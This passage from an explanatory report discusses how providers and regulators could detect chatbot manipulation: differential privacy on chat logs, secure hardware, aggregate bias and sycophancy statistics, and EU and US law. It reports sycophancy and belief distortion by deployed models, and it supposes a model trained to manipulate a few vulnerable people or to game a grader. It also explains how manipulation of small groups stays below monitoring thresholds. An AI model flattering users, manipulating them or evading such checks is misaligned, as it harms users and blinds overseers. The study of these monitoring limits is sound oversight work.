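Someone could also plant conversations to find out whether another user had discussed a topic. If the minimum group size were 50 accounts, a person who controlled 49 could have them all discuss the same rare illness. A group about that illness would then appear in the results only if at least one other user had discussed it. Anthropic considers this sort of attack impractical, partly because outsiders don't know in advance when a study will take its sample. But *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google, describes Clio as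 vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct private data, because it relies on filters that did well in tests and has no formal guarantee of privacy.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic barely depends on any one person's data. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the statistic, including some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

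$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so including one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's conversation is in the data, seeing the result can raise that to at most 52.5%.

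The standard way to achieve this for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number $x$ to the true count. Positive and negative values are equally likely, and large values are rarer than small ones:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $b$ is the scale of the noise, and $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the count. If each person contributes at most one conversation, $\Delta$ is 1, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scale is 10. The noise is then between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

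If a chatbot discouraged 30 people from voting, the published count would usually be between 0 and 60, so a reader could hardly tell whether anything had happened. If it discouraged 3,000, the count would usually be between 2,970 and 3,030, an error of no more than 1%.

Many people have more than one conversation. A study of Anthropic's coding tool, for instance, covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Someone who has 20 conversations of the relevant kind can change the count by 20, so hiding that person's contribution takes 20 times as much noise as hiding a single conversation.

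| Most conversations per person | Noise scale at ε = 0.1 | Usual published count when the truth is 30 | Usual published count when the truth is 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 to 60 | 2,970 to 3,030 |
| 20 | 200 | −570 to 630 | 2,400 to 3,600 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −2,970 to 3,030 | 0 to 6,000 |

The provider could keep the scale at 10 and promise to protect only single conversations, but the guarantee for someone with 20 conversations would then weaken to $\varepsilon = 2$, and the snoop's confidence could rise from 50% to 88%. Alternatively, the provider could cap how much each user contributes, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes. But a cap discards most of the data from the heaviest users, whom a chatbot may have the most time to influence.

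The guarantee also weakens with each new release. If a provider publishes a monthly count at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that includes one conversation per person, the total $\varepsilon$ for someone included in every count is 1.2 after a year.

### Differential privacy on real chat logs

Google researchers have built a version of Clio with this guarantee, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The software adds noise when it forms groups of conversations and again when it measures their sizes, then skips any group whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a preset list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords alone. It never receives the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them.

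The guarantee made Urania miss many topics. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those that a simplified, non-private version of Clio found in the same public dataset. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of Clio's topics. At the strictest, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8%. Even at the strictest setting, $\varepsilon$ was at least 4, which is a far weaker guarantee than the 0.1 in the example above.

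An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons, but it gave both systems' summaries average scores below 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the original conversations.

With more data, a much smaller $\varepsilon$ is practical. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The total $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.04, and the researchers never looked at an image or an individual prompt. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups, averaging about 2,600 each, and excluded any group with fewer than 50.

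But this guarantee also covers single conversations. For someone who had 25 of them during the 90-day study, the limit is 25 × 0.04 = 1, which would allow the snoop's chance to rise from 50% to 73%.

All these systems miss rare subjects, because a category that few people mention never passes the threshold for appearing in the results. Chen, Ni and colleagues partly get round this by having a model suggest extra categories without reading the conversations. An analyst could then look up "discouraging people from voting" even if the software hadn't found that category in the conversations, though the count would still be noisy.

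### Secure hardware

Differential privacy limits what a published statistic reveals, but the provider still has the conversations and can analyse them however it likes. Secure hardware can restrict the provider. Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read.

The processor can also issue a signed fingerprint of the program running in the TEE, a process called attestation. A user's device can check the fingerprint against a list of approved programs and send its encrypted data only if it finds a match. If the source code is public, outsiders can find out what an approved program does.

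*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that Google uses this approach to study AI features that run on people's own devices. In the system described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), a language model inside the TEE analyses the data, and Google receives only differentially private totals. According to slides from a USENIX conference in June 2026, Google's live version used a small model with 4 billion parameters and handled up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. Speed and memory were still serious challenges for models with more than 20 billion parameters. A small model can probably recognise that a conversation is about voting, but much larger open models have struggled to spot subtle rhetorical tricks.

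Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* claims that third parties could detect any tampering, as long as the trusted execution environment works correctly. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from May 2026, adds a layer of cryptography so that privacy depends less on any one safeguard.

Attestation could reduce the need to trust a provider that audits itself, because an outsider could confirm that the provider had run an agreed test for manipulation rather than a more lenient one. But attestation can't show that the provider tested every conversation, because the test's fingerprint would still match if the provider left out the gym's conversations.

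### Chats the operator can't read

Ordinary encryption protects a chat on its way to the provider, which then decrypts it so that the model can process it. Encrypted messaging apps prevent the provider from reading messages by giving the keys only to the people in the conversation. That doesn't work for a chatbot, because the provider's model is one of the two parties. Running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets it process the message without letting the provider's staff read it.

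Google says its Private AI Compute service makes a user's data unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". According to InfoQ (2025), the system keeps what people type only as long as it needs to answer them. OpenAI's Private Intelligence also doesn't need to store conversations.

These services protect users from a prying provider, but they also destroy evidence. If a user complains in March about advice from January, investigators may have only the copy on the user's device, if there is one. The provider could run a check inside the TEE during each conversation and release only a noisy total. But it would have to choose in advance what to check for, because it couldn't go back to old conversations after learning of a new kind of manipulation.

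### Influence aimed at a few people

Noise and minimum group sizes hide small groups, including small groups of victims. If a chatbot misleads 30 voters before a close council election and the minimum group size is 50, those voters never appear in the results.

Noise hides them nearly as well. Suppose a provider counts suspicious conversations for each of 10,000 deployers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with one conversation per person, and honest deployers have a true count of zero. If it investigates every deployer with a published count above 62, it will wrongly investigate about 10 honest ones. It will have a 2% chance of catching a deployer that manipulated 30 people, and a 95% chance of catching one that manipulated 85.

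Better software can't get round this, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy. If a deployer targets $k$ people and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, then

$$\text{chance of detection} \le \alpha\, e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, $k = 30$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum is 2%, which the Laplace mechanism already achieves. The provider can catch more cases only by accepting more false alarms or giving users weaker privacy.

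Sampling can miss a small group even earlier. A study that samples 250,000 of 250 million conversations has only about a 3% chance of including any of the 30.

All these protections depend on the number of people affected, not their share of users. If ChatGPT encouraged one in 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users to distrust their families, that would be 12,000 people, easily enough to appear in noisy totals if the analysis counted them together. But grouping conversations by what users had asked for might scatter these people across hundreds of groups, on topics such as homework, recipes and divorce.

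A provider also doesn't have to give deployers as much privacy as their users. It can read the gym's system prompt in full, even if the gym has only 30 customers. Reading the prompt won't help if it looks innocent, or if the model learned during training to manipulate a few vulnerable people. To find those cases, the provider would have to weaken its privacy protections, as Anthropic does when it searches for abuse, or review individual logs. Anthropic keeps secret how many groups Clio sorts conversations into, because abusers could use the number to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

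### Whether this is surveillance

Software that summarises private conversations is arguably a form of surveillance, even if no employee reads them. People who know about it may avoid asking about a medical symptom, a violent partner or an unpopular political view. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less, and that someone could misuse such a tool in ways that harm civil liberties. The outside experts they consulted also raised the question of government access to the data.

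Clio's developers reply that Anthropic restricts who can use the system and how long it keeps data, and that Clio doesn't support analysis by location. Having people read the conversations would expose more private information, and some of the material would distress the reviewers. The developers also published a description of the system. That is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it may make the chilling effect worse, because monitoring can only deter people who know about it.

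A huge archive of conversations is more dangerous when software can search it by meaning than when nobody has time to read it. That is true even though the provider has the logs anyway, as defenders could point out. Summarising a billion conversations would cost less than $500,000 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated. A government that obtained the logs could easily afford to find out which users had criticised it.

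Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it protects only what the provider releases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania does not address the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place. Secure hardware offers more protection if the provider keeps no unprotected copy of the logs, because a new analysis would need a new program that outsiders could inspect.

Monitoring can also expand once a provider has built the tools. Anthropic's first published studies used samples from particular weeks. Anthropic (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was sampling conversations every day and linking people's survey answers to their use of Claude.

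The deterrent effect of monitoring is hard to measure because the questions people decide not to ask don't appear in any log. A provider could randomly vary how prominently it tells users about the monitoring, then compare how often each group raises sensitive subjects. It would need a system like Clio to make that comparison without reading their chats. Any deterrence could also weaken counter-speech by discouraging people from using chatbots to check claims.

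Asking users for permission would answer much of the objection. METR's study, for instance, used only conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. But people who agree may differ from people who refuse, and someone who doesn't know that a chatbot is manipulating them has no special reason to agree.

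## What aggregate statistics can detect

Even if a provider could publish any total from its logs without exposing a single user, it would still have to decide what to count. To find out whether its chatbot is persuading people to support a proposed tram line, it could count how often the answers favour the tram. It could compare that share between groups of users, or before and after a model update. Or it could randomly assign people different versions of the model and survey their opinions some weeks later.

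Counts of answers describe what the chatbot wrote. Only the survey can show that anyone changed their mind because of it.

### Reading a lean in the answers

A lean can come from the questions. Suppose the model favours the tram in 80% of its answers when people ask for reasons to build it, and in 20% when they ask about the drawbacks. If people ask both questions equally often, half the answers favour the tram. Then the local paper runs a story about traffic jams, and 70% of users ask for reasons to build. The share of answers favouring the tram rises to

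$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 62\%,$$

although nobody has touched the model.

A chatbot may also favour one side because the evidence supports it. Chatbots should almost always answer that vaccines don't cause autism, and a provider that pushed the share of such answers towards 50% would make its chatbot worse. Answers about the tram are harder to judge, because nobody knows how often a fair adviser would favour it.

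Comparing groups doesn't remove these problems. If the chatbot favours the tram more often with students than with pensioners, it may be telling each group what they want to hear. Or the groups may be asking different questions, with students asking about fares and pensioners about the roadworks.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Among conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, these became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the increase to the new models, because different people may have started sending feedback, or users may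 have come to trust AI more.

A provider can hold the questions fixed by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each of a set of real conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The same method could count replies that favour the tram, but it would miss a model that steers people gradually, because the new model writes only the last reply.

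Another option is an A/B test, in which a provider gives different users different versions at the same time, normally at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early tests of this kind for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A change in who was asking is unlikely to explain a drop that large. But OpenAI measured only the replies, not their effect on users, who may ignore flattery.

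### Surveying people who had different versions

To measure an effect on opinions, the provider would ask users about the tram, assign them at random to one version or the other, and ask again later, much as Kalla did with the covert chatbot. News stories and arguments with relatives would affect both groups about equally, so any difference beyond chance would come from the model.

The comparison measures only the difference between versions. If the old and new models both move people five points towards the tram, the survey will show no difference. Detecting a lean that all versions share would require a control group of people who agreed to stay off chatbots for a while, or who used a version that didn't discuss the tram.

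A measured change also needs interpreting, since people who learn something may reasonably change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) surveyed people before and after they discussed policy proposals with AI models, and compared the changes with those from earlier Deliberative Polls, events where members of the public discuss an issue with balanced information. A quarter of participants were in a control group. This mattered because half the topics concerned chatbots, and merely using one could change someone's opinion of it. By this standard, a chatbot would be less worrying if it moved people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation did.

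### How many people a comparison needs

A common rule gives the number needed in each of two groups:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. With $n$ observations in each group, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 16 is $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, rounded. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 2 accounts for random error in both groups. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the required $n$.

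Suppose half the answers about the tram favour it, and the provider wants to detect a change of one percentage point. The variance of a yes-or-no measure with a share $p$ is $p(1-p)$, here 0.25, so

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} = 40{,}000 \text{ conversations per group.}$$

If privacy noise changed a count by up to 30 conversations, a percentage based on 40,000 conversations would change by less than 0.1 percentage points. A bigger problem is finding enough conversations. If one in 10,000 mentions the tram, the provider needs 400 million conversations in each group to find 40,000 that do. It could easily generate 40,000 test answers instead, but those would show how the model answers the test questions, not what real users read.

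For opinions, take the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD from Kalla's experiment. Measured in standard deviations, the variance is 1:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{0.034^2} \approx 13{,}800 \text{ people per group.}$$

Asking about opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of people a survey needs. If earlier attitudes correlate at 0.8 with later ones, they account for $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance. The required sample size then depends on the remaining 36%, and about 5,000 people per group are enough. Even with that correlation, Kalla's groups of roughly a thousand could reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 SD or more.

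A large provider could recruit 5,000 people per group. If one invited user in 20 completed both surveys, OpenAI would have to invite 200,000 people, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The people who answered might be unusual, though. If only one user in ten discussed the tram, the average effect would shrink to a tenth and the number of people needed would grow a hundredfold. The provider could avoid this dilution by choosing the version at random when someone first mentions the tram, and asking for their opinion before the model replies. But a sudden question about the tram might put people on their guard.

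### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot moves one person in a thousand by a full standard deviation and nobody else. The average effect is 0.001 SD, and detecting it would take 16 million people per group, or 5.8 million with the earlier survey.

Counting the harm directly would be far easier. Suppose a chatbot persuades one user in a thousand to cut off their family, and 1% of users would have done so anyway. Detecting the rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 170,000 people per group. The biggest providers could study that many people, but they would detect the rise only if someone had thought to ask whether people had cut off their families.

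Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for rare cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of the conversations, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that the government is plotting against them. If there were 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. The overall rate therefore falls as software's share of use grows, even if the rate for each subject stays the same.

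These figures describe potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief. They regard this as a minimum because users may never come back to report what happened.

A rate per conversation also gives little information about how many people are affected. If the 0.076% were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one affected conversation. If a few hundred unwell users accounted for most of the affected conversations, almost everyone else would have none. A provider could publish the rate per person alongside the rate per conversation.

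Opposite effects can also cancel out. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with everyone, raising support for the tram by five points among supporters and lowering it by five points among opponents. If the two sides were equal in number, half its answers would favour the tram and average opinion wouldn't change, but the city would become more divided. Reporting the two sides separately would reveal this.

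### What providers have published

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or stating political opinions as the model's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. The models showed more bias in response to angry liberal questions than to angry conservative ones.

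OpenAI also applied this grading to real traffic and found signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01% of all replies. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, as OpenAI acknowledges. Bias could be more common among political replies, affecting up to 1% of them if they made up 1% of all replies, or up to 10% if they made up only 0.1%. The study also left out behaviour tied to web search, which can affect the sources an answer relies on.

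Anthropic scores models on even-handedness, which includes how well they engage with opposing views and how often they refuse to answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), two Claude models scored 95%, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%), but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A model that defends one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence would score badly, but the score doesn't show whether a model's failures all favoured the same side.

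Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, careers, relationships or money. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the advice conversations where users pushed back.

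None of these figures measures a change in anyone's opinion. Anthropic concedes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed someone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people after they receive advice, which could reveal what they did next. Without a comparison group, though, the interviews would rely on people's own accounts of why they did it.

### Who chooses the measures and who can check them

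| Statistic | Who graded the replies | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of political bias | GPT-5 | An approximation, using the published definitions and sample questions |
| OpenAI's rate of political bias in real traffic | An automated grader using the same method | Nothing, without the logs |
| Anthropic's even-handedness score | Claude, with GPT-5 as a check | The whole test |
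| Anthropic's sycophancy rates in advice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing, without the logs |
| Sharma and colleagues' rates | Claude Opus 4.5 | The grading, on other conversations |

The providers chose what to measure in every row, although some of Sharma's co-authors work elsewhere. The providers also had political reasons to choose partisan bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that a July 2025 executive order tried to keep "woke" AI out of government but did not make clear how companies could comply. Outsiders have had some input. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, and Anthropic is working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle free expression.

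The choice of grader can change the result. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded 250 of the prompts, and its results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such an answer as bias.

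Outsiders can also ask users to rate models for slant, which doesn't require a provider's logs. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall suggests that companies could use such ratings to adjust their models and that policymakers could use them to evaluate bias. But people may see a slant in any answer that contradicts them, and they would fail to notice subtle persuasion.

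### A standard report, and how a provider could game it

The GPT-5.6 report has the beginnings of a standard format. It gives rates per 100,000 replies, compares the new model with the old one, and tests whether each change could be due to chance. OpenAI also checked the method by replaying conversations with the same model that had originally answered them. The estimated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The significance test was lenient, though, and would flag about one in ten unchanged categories as changed.

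A report on persuasion could use this format for a list of disputed questions. For each question, the provider would publish the share of answers favouring each side, the number of conversations behind it and the result of replaying them with the previous model. For a few questions, it would add a randomised survey and report the plausible range of the effect, with separate results for people who started on each side. Ideally, outsiders would pick the questions after the provider had finished training the model.

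The timing matters because a published measure easily becomes a target, and a company can then improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, tends to reward long ones. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the eight models in the GPT-5.6 report, but the lowest after OpenAI adjusted for length.

User approval is an even worse target. OpenAI said an update had made GPT-4o too flattering because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025). Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a provider that reported satisfaction as a sign of safety would be counting some of its worst conversations as safe.

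Training on a measure can still do some good. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The score fell by 64% on a fixed test, and sycophancy in live traffic fell by at least as much, so the improvement extended beyond the test questions. But if the same grader judged both, a model that had learned to get better scores from that grader without becoming less sycophantic would also appear to improve in both.

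Users' opinions are harder to fake than a grader's score, but they would make a strange target. A provider could get a perfect result with a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind, even when users believed a conspiracy theory. It could also get one by training the model to avoid every question on the list, and users would then have to ask another chatbot about the tram.

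## What the law forbids, requires and protects

Suppose a group that wants a tram line sets up a chatbot before a local referendum on it. The system prompt tells the model to win votes without admitting that this is its purpose. In the European Union, several laws may apply to the chatbot, but none clearly requires the group to show voters that instruction. In the United States, the group could argue that the Constitution protects the chatbot's arguments.

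### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

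1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

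The ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes. It can therefore cover a model that learned manipulative techniques in training. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The gym's chatbot, which only sells annual contracts, is a harder case. Hiding the sales goal looks like manipulation, because the Commission expects lawful persuasion to be open about the system's objectives. But an unwanted gym contract may not be significant harm. Although the number of victims counts towards significance, the effect on each person must still be material, so the ban doesn't seem to cover influence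 that moves a million people by one point each.

The gym is easier to pursue under consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm, only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. Even accurate information can break the rules if the seller presents it misleadingly. But the directive covers only commercial practices, so it is little help against a political campaign.

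The tram group's chatbot is also hard to fit under Article 5. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a vote for a tram is none of these. But the Commission also mentions broader societal harm, and it treats elections as a sensitive context in which false answers are harder to excuse as accidents. A regulator might have a stronger case if the chatbot had deceived voters about something that affected their health or savings.

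Proving a case is difficult without logs. A transcript could show the techniques, and the system prompt could show the objective. If the group kept neither, the regulator might have to rely on complaints and whatever users had saved.

The standard of proof is lower than the four conditions suggest. The European Commission asks only for a plausible causal link. The regulator can rely on scientific knowledge about likely effects, so test conversations and published experiments could support a case. They would be weaker evidence about a particular voter, who might have reached the same view anyway. The Commission also says that a system's opacity may affect conclusions about causation, but it doesn't say whether missing evidence should count against the company.

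The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could produce better evidence. They cover systems intended to influence a referendum or how people vote, if voters see the output directly. The tram group's chatbot is one such system. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the logs don't have to include full transcripts, and a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027.

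### Labels for chatbots and political advertising

Most of the AI Act's other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Article 50 requires chatbots to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The tram group would probably count as a provider, even if another company ran the underlying model.

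According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must tell users they are talking to a machine. It doesn't have to state the chatbot's purpose. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, health advice and AI companions. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a label of this kind did not measurably reduce persuasion.

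The Commission is stricter about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making bookings. It wants them to disclose whom they are acting for. A chatbot that texts voters for a campaign might count as an agent, while one that only answers questions on the campaign's website might not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

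Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission excludes news summaries visible only to the user who requested them. An unreviewed AI article about the tram would therefore need this label on the group's website but not in a private chat. Users lose little, since the general notice already covers the chat.

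The rules on political advertising come closer to requiring disclosure of intent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers messages sent "by any means" that are likely and designed to influence a vote, so a campaign's chatbot can count as political advertising. A political leaning that a model picked up in training probably doesn't count, because it must be clear from the message and its context, not only from its effects, that the message was designed to influence a vote.

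What the group must disclose depends on who runs the chatbot:

| | A paid firm runs it | The group runs it without paid help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious |
| Label naming the sponsor and the referendum | Yes | Probably not |
| Public notice of spending and funding | Yes | Probably not |
| Limits on targeting with personal data | Yes | Yes, if the replies count as targeting |

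The group could therefore avoid the political label by doing the work itself. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, only the chapter on targeting applies to in-house work, and that chapter doesn't contain the general labelling rules. A model company might also claim an exemption as a supplier of "purely ancillary" services, which include computer services. But the supplier must have no direct influence on the advertisement's content, and a company whose model writes every sentence would find that difficult to claim.

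The targeting rules could matter more. According to the European Commission's summary, campaigns may target people online only with data those people provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent. Profiling based on sensitive data is illegal, and EU law treats political opinions as sensitive. If a voter tells the tram chatbot that they are a conservative and it switches to arguments about property values, it is using personal data to address one person, which sounds like targeting. The group could respond that the chatbot was only answering a question.

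Even the full label would not tell users how the chatbot persuades or that it was instructed to hide its goal. Participants were told both in the experiment where disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its persuasive effect. The label is also designed for a fixed advertisement. The regulation requires online political advertisements to be kept in a public repository for seven years after they last appear, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's entry should contain its system prompt or every reply.

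### Access to conversations

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold for designation. OpenAI must assess risks to elections and mental health every year, undergo independent audits and share data with approved researchers. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

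Lawyers had debated whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service still qualifies if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The Commission has now accepted this for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system". They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants access to private chats.

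The DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) covers whatever is publicly accessible on the service, which excludes private sessions. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections, and to check whether the company has reduced them. They could ask how often ChatGPT's answers favoured one side of a dispute, or request a sample of logs. Regulators approve the researchers, so OpenAI can't pick only friendly ones. But it can ask regulators to amend a request that would expose confidential information, so access to raw conversations is far from certain.

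OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements in ChatGPT. Outsiders could look up an advertisement for an espresso machine and see who paid for it, but they couldn't see whether ChatGPT's advice above it had started to favour the same brand. The auditors might check for this during the audits if they thought of it.

The tram group and the gym are too small for these rules. The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the one their chatbots might run on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model directly and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Direct tests could reveal a bias the model learned in training, but not the tram group's instructions, which are in a system prompt. Outside researchers do not have these powers.

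### American state laws

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The table compares four state laws.

| Law | Chatbots covered | What users must learn | Regular reports to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Bots used to sell things or influence votes | That it is a bot, if the operator would otherwise be deceiving them | None |
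| Utah, 2025 | Mental-health chatbots | That it is an AI, and who sponsors any product it advertises | None |
| New York, 2025 | Companions | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours in long conversations | None |
| California, 2025 | Companions | That it is an AI, if they might be misled, with regular reminders for children | Yearly, from July 2027 |

Of these, only California's 2018 law targets political persuasion, and the tram group could comply with it by disclosing that its chatbot is a bot. Utah's law comes closest to requiring chatbots to disclose intent, because it makes a commercial motive visible during the conversation. It would not cover the gym's chatbot unless the gym offered something resembling therapy.

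The yearly reports that California requires from chatbot companies could be a model for reports on persuasion. Companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information. But referrals are much easier to count than attempts to manipulate someone, and the reports won't show whether a chatbot made anyone's condition worse. The law also excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service.

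### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked with the app's chatbots for months before his death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, partly because users have a right to receive it.

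In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not ready at that early stage to treat the output as speech, because the company had not adequately explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the question.

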